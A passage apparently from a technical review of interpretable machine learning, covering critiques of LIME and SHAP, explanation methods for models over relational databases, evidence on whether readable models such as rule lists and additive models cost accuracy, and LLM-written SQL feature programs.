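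The fifth step doesn't follow as it stands, because the lender can compare the network's predictions with what borrowers later did, even if nobody can explain the predictions. Afroogh and colleagues, who are about as critical of post-hoc explanations as Rudin, recommend having experts verify predictions instead.

Rudin's other argument is that even an explanation that always matches the black box's output might rely on different features, as in the postcode example. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in all the datasets Rudin has used. COMPAS also seems to be nonlinear, so a linear model that adjusts for age and history could miss some of their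 effect and attribute it to race. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't use race beyond these correlations. Conditional SHAP similarly substitutes one correlated feature for another when it credits *x*₂.

Rudin suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead. This seems right, because a summary that links COMPAS scores to race could be accurate and important, but it isn't evidence about which inputs the program uses.

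An explanation can also be too incomplete to be useful. Rudin shows two saliency maps (pictures marking the parts of an image that most affect the output) for the same image, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look nearly the same, and neither shows how the network uses the marked parts to produce its output.

An explanation of a model can't reveal some errors, such as mistyped inputs. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, which people type in from a survey. Rudin calculates that if they mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the surveys will contain at least one error.

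### Attacks and disagreements, 2019 to 2024

Slack and colleagues provided the best-known evidence against LIME and SHAP several years ago. They imagined a developer who wants to deploy a discriminatory model and has to let regulators run it, though not look inside. LIME and SHAP test a model largely on artificial cases, which tend to look different from real ones. The developer can therefore train a detector to tell them apart, then send real cases to the discriminatory model and artificial ones to a harmless model. In the copied-input example, this amounts to choosing *a* and *b* to get whatever credits the developer wants.

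They built such systems for three datasets, covering 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. The discriminatory models used only race for the first two datasets and only gender for the third. The harmless models used one or two innocuous-looking features, such as loan payments as a share of income. The detector was a random forest of 100 trees, trained on 90% of each dataset. Slack and colleagues report that the explanations didn't identify race or gender as an important feature for any case in the remaining 10%.

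This is strong evidence that LIME and SHAP can't protect a regulator from a dishonest developer. It is weaker evidence about honest developers, whose models have no such switch. The models still discriminated on real cases, so a simpler audit comparing decisions across real defendants of different races would have revealed the trick immediately. Researchers have since proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

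Even without a trick, the developer can choose the explanation. Krishna and colleagues (2024), cited by Levi-Yosefi and colleagues, found that well-motivated methods often disagree about which features matter and that there is no principled basis for preferring one ranking. Bordt and colleagues (2022) examined what this means when the parties' interests conflict. According to Günther and colleagues' summary of that paper, explanations vary with the method and its settings, and they fail to serve their purpose in many legal contexts. A lender that wanted to draw less attention to *x*₁ could switch from interventional to conditional SHAP and halve the attribution to *x*₁ without stating anything false.

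Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorems, also from 2024, added proofs to a debate that had relied on examples. Günther and colleagues describe them as showing that, in general settings, feature credits often fail as a test of a model's properties; if so, better software won't solve the problem.

### What has followed since 2025

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, tested whether explanations assign importance to features only because they correlate with the output. In their example with tabular data, one feature is pure noise during training, so there is no reason for the model to rely on it. After training, they make it correlate with the outcome. A good explanation should still assign it little importance, but LIME and SHAP were prone to treating it as important. The paper's proposed fix checks whether importance scores stay stable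 under small changes that leave the prediction the same. On synthetic data, it reduced the paper's measure of the problem by only 1.8% on average.

Günther and colleagues asked what an explanation adds to the prediction. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who knows only that the lender uses some decision tree. The refusal rules out every tree that would have accepted them. An explanation is informative, in the paper's sense, if it also narrows down how the model could treat other people. This is a weak requirement, since a restriction on a tiny group of similar applicants is enough.

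For trees of unlimited depth, SHAP fails even this test. An applicant's SHAP credits depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put each person who shares no value with the applicant in a leaf so small that it contains no case that does. It can then decide those people in any way and still produce the same credits. For trees with a known maximum depth, SHAP is informative, because a tree of depth *K* has at most 2ᴷ leaves and can therefore make only a limited number of exceptions.

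The other methods follow the same pattern:

- Weak counterfactuals are uninformative for arbitrarily deep trees. The network might accept a score of 600 and refuse 601.
- Strong counterfactuals are informative, because every case closer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant.
- Anchors, which are rules such as "95% of people with scores below 600 get refused", are informative for deep trees only if the percentage is 100.

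Collecting more explanations doesn't help either, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. Surprisingly, they also hold for additive models built from unlimited trees, even though interventional SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly (after subtracting its average). SHAP recovers the contribution only at the inputs being explained, and with unlimited trees it can jump to any value elsewhere.

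These theorems are worst-case results about what a recipient can conclude with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that are only very probable for future work. For example, an applicant might reasonably guess that a lender who accepts 600 also accepts 601. The SHAP theorem for trees also assumes continuous data, in which two people almost never share an exact value, but thousands of applicants have exactly one missed payment. Günther and colleagues also prove that SHAP is informative for models that are constant on the cells of a known, finite grid, as long as the data cover the whole grid. SHAP is no longer informative if the data lie only on the diagonal, as when *x*₂ copies *x*₁.

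Still, the results suggest that a lender could fix this by publishing a guarantee along with the explanation, such as a limit on the tree's depth or a promise that a higher credit score never hurts an applicant. This restores part of Rudin's position, because explanations support firm conclusions only if the model is fairly simple in a way the recipient knows about. Günther and colleagues agree that local explanations remain a helpful heuristic for exploring data and debugging.

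### Explaining models that read a whole database

So far, each model has received a fixed row of features. In relational deep learning, the model takes the database itself as input. Software turns the database into a graph, with a node for every row and a link wherever a foreign key connects two rows. A graph neural network encodes each row as a list of numbers, then repeatedly updates each list using the lists of the linked rows. After two rounds of updates, customer 4471's list contains information from their loans and from the instalments on those loans. The network makes its prediction from that list. Nobody wrote a query for missed payments, so an auditor has none to inspect.

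Rissaki, Fountalis and colleagues (2026), in *Database Views as Explanations for Relational Deep Learning*, explain such models with database views, which are named queries whose results people can use like tables. The idea is to keep whatever the view returns, scramble the rest of the database, and run the model again. If the predictions barely change, the view contains nearly everything the model needs. The best explanation has the lowest value of

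(average change in predictions) + *λ* × (cost of the views)

A view can select columns, links between tables, or rows that meet a condition. The length penalty counts these columns, links or conditions, and *λ* sets how much brevity matters, much as the penalty on leaves does in a decision tree.

An explanation that ranks only columns can miss a link between tables that a model relies on. Rissaki and colleagues trained models on two artificial tasks about records in a table *R*, which had linked rows in tables *S* and *T*. In the first task, the answer was yes if a record had at least three linked rows in *S* with a flag set to true. In the second, at least three linked rows in *S* were enough, whatever their flags. For the first model, the method picked out the flag column and the link between *R* and *S*. For the second, it picked out the link but no columns. That model was counting rows,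 as a lender's model might count a customer's loans without using any details about them.

Checking every possible set of columns would take too long, so the method uses mask learning. Each column gets a number between 0 and 1, which sets how much the software blends the column's real values with values from random rows. Training pushes these numbers as low as it can without changing the predictions much, and the explanation keeps the columns whose numbers stay high. Rissaki and colleagues tested the method on RelBench, a public collection of databases and prediction tasks. It was more efficient than alternatives that treated the model as a black box, and its explanations were better in most cases. For most tasks, they also got models of similar quality using a fraction of the database.

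The views are readable SQL, but the model is still a black box. Knowing that the flag and the link matter doesn't tell a reader that the threshold is three. Rudin's criticism of saliency maps also applies here.

### Do the methods agree?

Levi-Yosefi and colleagues compared four ways of scoring a database's columns by their importance to a model's predictions as a whole:

- Single-column ablation replaces one column with a neutral value, such as its average, and measures how much the predictions change.
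- Monte Carlo Shapley estimates Shapley values by adding columns in many random orders.
- Kernel SHAP estimates them from a sample of 3,000 sets of columns.
- Mask learning is Rissaki and colleagues' method.

The study covered eight tasks on four databases, which ranged from 98,000 rows of Formula 1 results to 41.3 million rows from an events app. Half were regression tasks, where the model predicts a number, such as a driver's average finishing position. The others were classification tasks, such as predicting whether a driver will fail to finish a race. The main experiments used two types of graph network. A third type of model gave similar results for the first three methods.

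The methods agreed much more in regression than in classification, whichever network they were explaining. For one network in the finishing-position task, for example, all four gave their top score to drivers' positions in earlier races. Ablation and the two Shapley methods often gave similar rankings. Mask learning frequently differed, which makes sense because it looks for a group of columns that is sufficient as a whole instead of scoring each column's contribution separately.

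Agreement among the first three is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of them removed columns by substituting the same neutral values, and any distortion from those values would affect all three. Even the two Shapley methods sometimes disagreed, although they estimate the same quantity and their estimates had stopped changing. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the methods work, but two sound estimates of the same quantity should agree, so at least one was probably still inaccurate.

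Nobody could check the estimates against the exact values. The paper proves that computing those values, with its measure of prediction change, is intractable in general, even for a linear model on a single table. The crudest method, single-column ablation, was also the fastest. It was a median of 9.3 times faster than Kernel SHAP, which was a median of 37 times faster than Monte Carlo Shapley.

The usual test of an explanation didn't settle the disagreements. It measures how much predictions change when the software removes the top-ranked columns or keeps only those. In one clinical-trial task, Kernel SHAP and mask learning scored almost the same, although the similarity between their rankings was only 0.68, where 1 is full agreement. Different sets of columns can preserve predictions equally well, so Levi-Yosefi and colleagues suggest checking whether a conclusion holds under more than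 one method.

### Leaving out impossible cases

Many developers still flatten a database into one table before training, which can hide facts that an explanation needs. In Lee and colleagues' example, a table of loan applicants includes both age and life stage, although age determines life stage. One rejected applicant is 35, and their life stage is "middle". Kernel SHAP assigns life stage the largest credit for the decision, 0.23. It calculates this by running the model on people who can't exist, such as a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older".

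Lee and colleagues' method, RelShap, finds such rules in the database's structure, the query that built the table, and the data. It then computes Shapley values using only combinations that satisfy those rules. If the software fixes the age at 35, it must also set life stage to "middle". For this applicant, the credit for life stage falls to zero and age becomes the top feature. The method can also trace a row back to its source. Only one applicant in the example is 35, so fixing the age also fixes that person's employment and total transactions.

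To test RelShap against a known answer, Lee and colleagues built a model that depends only on age for every possible applicant but reacts to life stage for impossible combinations of the two. They measured how often each method broke the rule linking age and life stage. The rate was 31.8% for Kernel SHAP, 4.8% for conditional SHAP, 5.1% for ManifoldShap (which tries to stay close to realistic data) and 0% for RelShap. Only RelShap always ranked age above life stage. Reusing results for sets of features that the rules make equivalent saves time without changing the credit each feature gets.

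The test assumes that the model's behaviour on impossible cases doesn't matter, which is the point in dispute. The model did react to life stage, so Kernel SHAP's output was partly true of the program. RelShap also has the weakness of the conditional version. In the copied-input example, each input determines the other, so RelShap would give 0.25 to each, including the one the model never reads. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested the explanations on people and that a false rule inferred from a small dataset would distort the results.

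An impossible combination of inputs can also become possible after deployment. If age and life stage come from the same database row, a 35-year-old can't be "older". But if the lender takes age from the application and buys life stage from a marketing company, the two can conflict, and how the model handles that conflict may decide the loan. An auditor of that system would need to examine the mismatched cases that RelShap leaves out.

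## Does a readable model cost accuracy?

The weaknesses of post-hoc explanations would be easier to accept if black boxes predicted much better than readable models. A lender, for example, might tolerate a doubtful explanation in return for fewer bad loans. Researchers disagree about whether lenders have to choose between accuracy and a model they can read.

One view is that making a model readable always reduces its accuracy. A readable model must take a restricted form, such as a short tree or a sum of curves, and the best predictor may not fit that form. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) write that transparent models historically lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks. They also describe an "alignment tax", the capability a network may lose when developers force its internal representations to match human concepts.

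On the training data, the best model in a restricted class, such as readable models, by definition can't be more accurate than the best model in a larger class that contains the restricted one. On new cases, the model from the restricted class can be more accurate, because a larger class gives the training algorithm more ways to fit chance patterns in the training data.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are necessarily less accurate. The claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and missed payments, where Rudin argues that neural networks and boosted trees often do no better than logistic regression or rule lists. Rudin also points out that DARPA, the American defence research agency, drew its chart of a smooth trade-off between accuracy and explainability without units on the axes or any underlying data.

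Rudin also describes a case where readability improved accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret the results, they were able to correct the data and discard false assumptions, which improved performance significantly.

### The Rashomon set

The theoretical case for Rudin's position rests on the Rashomon set, which contains all the models in a class that are nearly as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set for a class of models *F* and a tolerance *θ* as

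*R*(*F*, *θ*) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f̂*) + *θ* }

Here *L*(*f*) is the average error of model *f* on the training data, and *f̂* is the model in *F* with the lowest error. Suppose the lender's best model gets 120 of 1,000 past loans wrong and *θ* is 0.01. The Rashomon set then contains every model in *F* that gets at most 130 wrong.

If the Rashomon set is large, it probably contains a simple model. For example, if the simple models were a random sample from a class of 100,000 complex models, and 1% of that class were in the Rashomon set, a sample of 526 would have a better than 99% chance of including a good model. If only 0.1% were in the set, the sample would need about 5,156 models for the same chance. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would choose simple models at random.

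Their main theorem replaces the random sample with two assumptions. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within some distance *δ*, and the error must change smoothly with distance. For example, a small tree that agrees with the lender's best model on 990 of the 1,000 loans can make at most ten more errors. The Rashomon set can be filled with balls that don't overlap, each containing all the models within *δ* of a central one. Each ball contains at least one simple model, and no two balls share one. A larger set has room for more balls, so it must contain more simple models.

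### Why noise helps simple models

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, argue that unpredictable outcomes make large Rashomon sets more likely. Whether a borrower repays depends partly on things that happen after the application, such as losing a job. Their argument has four steps:

1. Noise in the outcomes makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample.
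2. This widens the gap between performance on the training data and on new data.
3. A developer who notices the gap switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
4. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models is close to the best.

The fourth step holds because the number of bad models grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones as a model class gets more complex. Semenova and colleagues prove this for decision trees under certain assumptions and observe it on 19 datasets.

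Noise also directly narrows the gap between models' error rates. If each outcome flips with probability *ρ*, a model's expected error changes from *L* to *ρ* + (1 − 2*ρ*)*L*. For example, if a fifth of the outcomes flip, expected errors of 5% and 10% become 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three.

How reassuring this is depends on the source of the noise. If the noise reflects real chance in borrowers' lives, the complex model's advantage really is only three points. If it comes from clerks recording the wrong outcome, the simple model's error rate on what borrowers actually did is still five points higher, and some of its mistakes are counted as correct because they match the wrong records.

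### Which premise can fail?

The most vulnerable assumption is that every good model has a simple neighbour, because the simple models might all lie in a part of the class far from the good ones. Semenova, Rudin and Parr concede that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin, Zhong and colleagues defend the assumption for trees by noting that any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single, deeper tree. But that tree may be far too deep to read, so the lender still has to find out whether a short one comes close to the ensemble.

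The Rashomon set can also be tiny. Rudin and colleagues give the example of outcomes that a complicated function determines without noise. This helps explain why surrogate models of black boxes are often unfaithful. A surrogate learns the black box's outputs, which are outcomes of this kind, whereas a readable model trained on real loans only has to predict noisy repayments.

Another gap in the argument is that a simpler model may still not be readable. Noise might lead a developer to reduce a tree's depth from 14 to 10, which satisfies the third step, but a tree of depth 10 can still have 1,024 leaves.

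### Short rules against COMPAS

The best-known comparison is between COMPAS, the proprietary score for predicting rearrest, and this rule list from CORELS:

1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if they are 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if they have more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

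*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports a mean accuracy of 66.5% for CORELS rule lists and 66.0% for COMPAS across ten test samples of the ProPublica data from Broward County, Florida. The comparison counts every medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of rearrest, so it ignores finer differences between scores. Dressel and Farid found in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018) that a linear model with only two features performed nearly the same as COMPAS, which has 137.

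These results are a strong argument against buying COMPAS for its accuracy, but a weak test of whether complexity helps, because they compare a short public rule with a secret one. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine learning algorithm, and its documentation indicates that it would be interpretable if the company published it.

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) provides a better test, using random forests, XGBoost and other modern methods as well as COMPAS. It covers 1,954 people in Broward County and about 250,000 records from Kentucky, and the models predict six kinds of reoffending over two time periods. Each model is scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random person who reoffended above a random person who didn't. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

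For two-year predictions, the best readable model and the best baseline differed by 0.3 to 1.7 points (hundredths of AUC) in Broward and 0.7 to 0.9 points in Kentucky. For six-month predictions, the largest gaps were 2.6 points in Broward and 1.5 in Kentucky. XGBoost was the best baseline on every Kentucky task, perhaps because a larger dataset lets a complex model learn more.

The type of readable model mattered too. In Broward, the best results mostly came from explainable boosting machines and another additive method, while CART, a greedy tree algorithm from 1984, consistently did worst. In Kentucky, the weakest readable models were short scoring systems. One gave a point each for having at least two, three and five prior arrests, then converted the total into a probability between 12% and 73%. So the evidence for near-equal accuracy is much stronger for additive models with a dozen or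 more features than for very short scoring rules.

Moving a model to a new place reduced its performance more than making it readable did. When predicting general reoffending over two years, baseline models trained in Kentucky scored 3.5 to 6.0 points lower in Broward than models trained there. Among models trained in Broward and tested in Kentucky, baseline models scored 5.1 to 8.6 points lower than those trained in Kentucky, and readable models scored 4.6 to 12.0 points lower.

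### Credit and health data

Credit data show a similar pattern. In 2018, FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan default and then explain it. One team submitted a readable additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin and colleagues report these results on the competition's 23-feature dataset:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (readable) | 73.8% | 0.806 |
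| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The results varied by about two points across test samples, so the small differences at the top of the table mean little. A single tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%. GOSDT, the optimal search method, found it in 8.1 seconds.

Newer evidence includes stronger black boxes called tabular foundation models, which are networks already trained on many tables. They use a new dataset's labelled rows as context to predict further rows without more training. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares two such models, TabICL and TabPFN v2, with an explainable boosting machine and other methods. With one set of features, the boosting machine scored 0.8430, the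 same as XGBoost, while CatBoost (another boosted-tree method) scored 0.8439 and TabICL scored 0.8440.

Before the comparison, the researchers set 0.005 as the largest difference they would ignore. The boosting machine was no worse than any competitor by that standard, with any of the feature sets. It scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took over 19 minutes on a graphics processor. The paper attributes differences in reported accuracy to target leakage, which occurs when a feature reveals the outcome. For example, a survey question about heart medication could reveal a diagnosis that the model is supposed to predict.

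This is only one prediction problem, and foundation models seem to do better on others. *TabTune* (2025), which presents a software library for these models, reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. If an additive model only matches boosted trees, it will be less accurate than foundation models by about the same amount. A gap of two points would mean 20,000 more wrong decisions in a million loan applications. *TabTune* adds that boosted trees may still be better for large, well-labelled datasets from a single field, because they are simpler and cheaper to run.

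The broadest recent comparison of readable models is *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, which tests 16 methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting numbers. Methods that explicitly keep models small took significantly longer to train, so making a model readable may take extra computing time. But a lender can't use a ranking of readable methods to work out how much accuracy it would gain from a black box.

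### Rules written by language models

A language model can write a readable predictor instead of making the predictions itself, much as Huang and colleagues' system writes SQL queries before deployment. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tried this on 4,500 profiles of startup founders. Only 9% of the founders had succeeded, meaning their company went public, was bought or raised more than $500 million.

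GPT-5.2 received 120 founder profiles, half from successful founders, and wrote 30 short Python rules, such as "attended a top-50 university and previously sold a company or took one public". The software kept rules that matched between 1% and 50% of founders and picked out successful founders significantly more often than chance. It then grouped founders by the rules they matched, showed GPT-5.2 where the rules worked poorly, and prompted it for 30 more. A logistic regression combined the remaining rules into a prediction.

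The main measures were precision, the share of chosen founders who succeeded, and recall, the share of successful founders that the method chose. *F*₀.₅ combines them, giving more weight to precision:

*F*₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

| Method | Precision | Recall | Reported *F*₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules after the first round | 30.6% | 21.0% | 27.7% |
| Rules after the second round | 37.5% | 16.3% | 25.0% |
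| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 16.3% | 25.7% |
| o3 | 43.2% | 7.4% | 21.5% |
| Leading venture capital firms | 23.0% | 5.2% | 10.7% |

Mahesh and colleagues conclude that the final rules outperform GPT-4o, but if the reported figures are right, they do so only on precision. The second-round figures are also inconsistent, because a precision of 37.5% and a recall of 16.3% give an *F*₀.₅ of 29.8%, not the reported 25.0%. Averaging across test samples could explain a small difference, but probably not one this large. GPT-5 had a precision of about 59% but an *F*₀.₅ of only about 16%, because it chose very few founders.

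The test was also biased in the rules' favor. The software filtered them using all 4,500 founders before dividing the data for cross-validation, so the outcomes of the test founders influenced which rules were kept. Some rules also look fragile. The one with the highest success rate in the second round matched only 0.38% of founders, or about 17 people, well below the stated minimum of 1%.

Even without these problems, the comparison wouldn't show how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable. The competing language models judged founders directly, and none of the listed competitors was a conventional black box trained on the same data. The study still shows that an investor can get predictions from a language model's rules that anyone can inspect and rerun.

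*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares rules written by a language model with other machine learning methods on patient data. One part of the system extracts statistical patterns from the training data, and another asks the language model for relevant medical knowledge and sensible thresholds. The language model uses both to write a program, then makes small edits in response to the program's errors. The program can be a tree of conditions or a scoring system, and the system keeps each valid version.

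Xu and colleagues report performance comparable to state-of-the-art methods on datasets including UK Biobank and the hospital database MIMIC. The rules had the clearest advantage when patients were few or the outcome was very rare. This makes sense, because a blood pressure threshold from medical knowledge can replace one that a small dataset would estimate badly. In a simulation where the available measurements changed, the system could also revise its old rules instead of starting again.

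### Steerling-8B

Text is a harder case than tables because individual words mean little without their context. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model, Steerling-8B, readable from the start. They created a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. They then inserted a concept module just before the layer that scores each possible output token.

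The module splits the network's internal state into a part made of known concepts, *k*, a part made of concepts without human names, *u*, and a residual, *r*. If *W*ᵧ is the list of weights for token *y*, the token's score is

score(*y*) = *k* · *W*ᵧ + *u* · *W*ᵧ + *r* · *W*ᵧ

The first term divides further into one contribution per known concept. If the token "loan" gets 2.1 from a banking concept, 0.5 from other known concepts, 0.8 from the unknown part and 0.1 from the residual, its score is exactly 3.5. Unlike a LIME explanation, this sum is the calculation the model performs.

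The exactness covers only that last step, not how the network detected the banking concept. The concept module has only 4% of the model's parameters. The unknown part and the residual have exact sizes but no human meaning. A concept's label could also be misleading, because the sum is exact whatever the concepts are called. In effect, Steerling-8B ends in an additive model whose inputs come from a black box.

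Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times more computing power. Some of the difference probably comes from that gap in computing power, and the models also differ in their data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of readability on accuracy.

Their controlled experiments are more informative. They trained two types of language model with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. Models with the module performed slightly worse, by the same amount at every scale. Larger models relied more on concepts and less on the residual.

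Steerling-8B may lose little accuracy partly because some of its parts are unnamed, which leaves it not fully readable. Gao and colleagues explain that a strict concept bottleneck, which makes every prediction from a fixed set of concepts, often loses accuracy because it discards any useful information the concepts don't capture. Designs with a side channel for that information give up some fidelity to gain capability.

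### When is the gap small, large or unknown?

For tables with meaningful features and noisy outcomes, such as those used to predict loan default, rearrest and many medical outcomes, the accuracy gap between a good additive model and boosted trees is usually small, often less than one or two points. A developer can easily check whether a readable model is likely to do as well by training several different black boxes. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set (the set of models with near-best accuracy) is probably large, and Rudin and colleagues recommend trying to match them with a modern readable method. The TreeFARMS algorithm can list every near-optimal small tree, so experts can choose one that makes sense to them.

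The accuracy gap is likely to be large when an outcome has little noise and depends on many features acting together. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose performance on datasets dominated by such high-order interactions. *BAM* (2026) uses a simple formula for each pair of features, which makes interactions easier to read but helps only if pairwise terms are enough to predict the outcome.

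Raw images and text pose a different problem, because a short rule about individual pixels or words would be useless. Rudin describes image classifiers that compare parts of a bird with typical examples from each species and are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. The final comparison is readable, but a deep network still determines which parts count as similar.

The accuracy gap is largely unknown between readable models and tabular foundation models across many kinds of data, and between rules written by language models and well-tuned black boxes. It is also largely unknown for concept-based language models at the scale of the leading commercial systems. General benchmarks can't settle the question for a lender, because each lender has its own applicants and features. Rudin suggests requiring any organisation that introduces a black box for high-stakes decisions to report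 how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The lender would then have to train both kinds of model, and an auditor could see how much accuracy it gained by giving up readability.

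## Can a predictor built from database queries be readable by design?

Most of the comparisons above started from a finished table with one row per person. A lender has to build that table first, because its records are in separate tables of customers, loans and instalments, and one customer may have any number of loans. Relational learning studies how to make predictions from linked tables like these. A developer can feed the whole database to a neural network, which learns what to take from each table, or keep the database outside the model and compute features from it with queries.

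### Absorbing the database or querying it

Fey, Hu and colleagues (2023) argued for absorption in *Relational Deep Learning*, using the kind of graph network that Rissaki and colleagues later tried to explain. They objected that building features by hand is slow and must be redone when the data change, that people choose features more or less arbitrarily and can try only a small fraction of the possibilities, and that summaries such as counts lose detail. They also pointed to image recognition, where accuracy rose sharply once networks learned from raw pixels instead of hand-chosen filters.

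In *RELBENCH*, Robinson, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) measured the labour that absorption saves. They recruited a data scientist with five years' experience in finance to build features for 15 prediction tasks. The data scientist could spend up to four hours exploring the data and one hour thinking of features, with no limit on the time for writing SQL. Each task took 12.3 hours and 878 lines of code on average. The graph network needed about half an hour and 56 lines, not counting code shared across tasks, and it matched or beat the data scientist's models on 11 of the 15 tasks.

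Some newer networks don't need training on the lender's own data. *KumoRFM-2* (Hudovernik, López and colleagues, 2026) presents one already trained on many real and artificial databases. A lender would describe what it wants to predict, and the system would collect up to about 10,000 past cases with known outcomes, along with the rows linked to each. The network would then use these examples to predict new cases in a single pass.

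With either kind of network, an auditor has no feature query to read. But if a predictor's only inputs are the results of seven SQL statements, the auditor can read all seven and be sure that nothing else in the applicant's records affects the prediction.

### Queries before language models

Querying is the older approach. Inductive logic programming, which took shape in the early 1990s, searches for logical rules that fit the known outcomes when combined with the facts in a database. A rule for the lender might be "a customer will default if they have an unsecured loan with a missed instalment".

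TILDE, which Hendrik Blockeel and Luc De Raedt introduced in 1998, puts such conditions into a decision tree. Each question in the tree is a query about the case. The first might be whether the customer has any loan with a missed instalment. If so, the next can be whether that same loan is for more than 10,000. A tree trained on one row per customer can't refer back to a particular loan. A small relational tree is readable by design, but finding a good one is slow because there are many possible queries to try at each step.

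Deep feature synthesis, which James Max Kanter and Kalyan Veeramachaneni published in 2015, follows every chain of foreign keys up to a set length and applies standard summaries, such as counts, averages and maximums, to each column it reaches. It does not search for meaningful questions. For the lender, following one key gives each customer's number of loans and their average size, and following two gives features such as the highest average instalment on any of the customer's loans. A conventional model then trains on the resulting table.

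Each feature has a clear definition, but there can be a great many features. Hayler, Flöge and colleagues (2026) point out in *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* that the number of chains grows exponentially with their length. In their experiments, the shortest setting, two steps, was about as accurate as three or four, so many of the features added by longer chains may be unnecessary.

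The method also summarises each column separately, which can hide what happened in a single row. Suppose two customers each have a large instalment and a small one. The first pays the large one late and the small one on time, and the second does the reverse. Their summaries are identical because both have one large instalment and one late payment. Hudovernik and colleagues built an artificial task of this kind. Models that relied on separate summaries did no better than chance, while their network made no mistakes.

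Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Tabular Foundation Models Excel on Relational Data They Have Never Seen*, reply that every fixed summary loses something, whether or not a neural network produces it. Tabular foundation models given simple summaries beat foundation models built for databases on all six of the paper's benchmarks. They add that anyone who knows which combination matters can append it as a new column. For the lender, that column would count instalments that were both large and late, but it is hard to know that this combination matters.

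### How RelAgent works

RelAgent, the system from Huang and colleagues that the first section introduced, gives this job to a language model. In the main experiments, GPT-5.2 has up to 60 turns to search for good features, and it can do three things:

1. It explores the database with read-only SQL, for example to find out which tables exist and how they link.
2. It submits a feature program, which is a fixed set of SQL queries, together with a choice among seven types of tree ensemble and their settings. The software trains that model on past cases and returns its score on validation data, which are later cases with known outcomes.
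3. It queries a record of its earlier trials, which holds the prediction and true outcome for every validation case, to see where a program went wrong.

The software runs the search five times and keeps the program and model with the highest validation score. It then removes the agent. After that, the database runs the fixed queries and an ordinary fitted model turns the results into predictions.

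Let *D* be the database, including the known outcomes of the training cases, *e* the customer and *t* the moment of prediction. Each query *q*ⱼ turns these into one or more feature values. A program of *n* queries therefore produces the list

*Φ*(*D*, *e*, *t*) = ( *q*₁(*D*, *e*, *t*), …, *q*ₙ(*D*, *e*, *t*) )

and the prediction is

*ŷ* = *f*( *Φ*(*D*, *e*, *t*) )

where *f* is the fitted model. The search looks for the combination of queries and model settings whose predictions score best on the validation data. The software then fits *f* again on the training and validation cases together.

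If the lender used this system, the agent might write the following query for large, late payments. The table `eval_table` holds one row for each application that needs a prediction.

```sql
SELECT a.row_id,
       COUNT(i.loan_id) AS large_late_12m
FROM eval_table AS a
LEFT JOIN loans AS l
  ON l.customer_id = a.customer_id
LEFT JOIN instalments AS i
  ON  i.loan_id = l.loan_id
  AND i.amount > 500
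  AND i.paid_on > i.due_on
  AND i.paid_on < a.applied_on
  AND i.due_on >= a.applied_on - INTERVAL '12 months'
GROUP BY a.row_id;
```

For each application, the query counts instalments over 500 that fell due in the previous 12 months and that the customer had paid late by the time they applied. It groups by application instead of by customer, so someone who applies twice gets two counts. A careful reader would also notice that it leaves out instalments the customer never paid, because they have no payment date. The lender would need another query to count those.

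Two applicants who get the same results from every query must get the same prediction. Anyone who has the queries can also check whether they read a given column, such as race, which outsiders couldn't do with COMPAS.

### Is anything lost by leaving the database outside?

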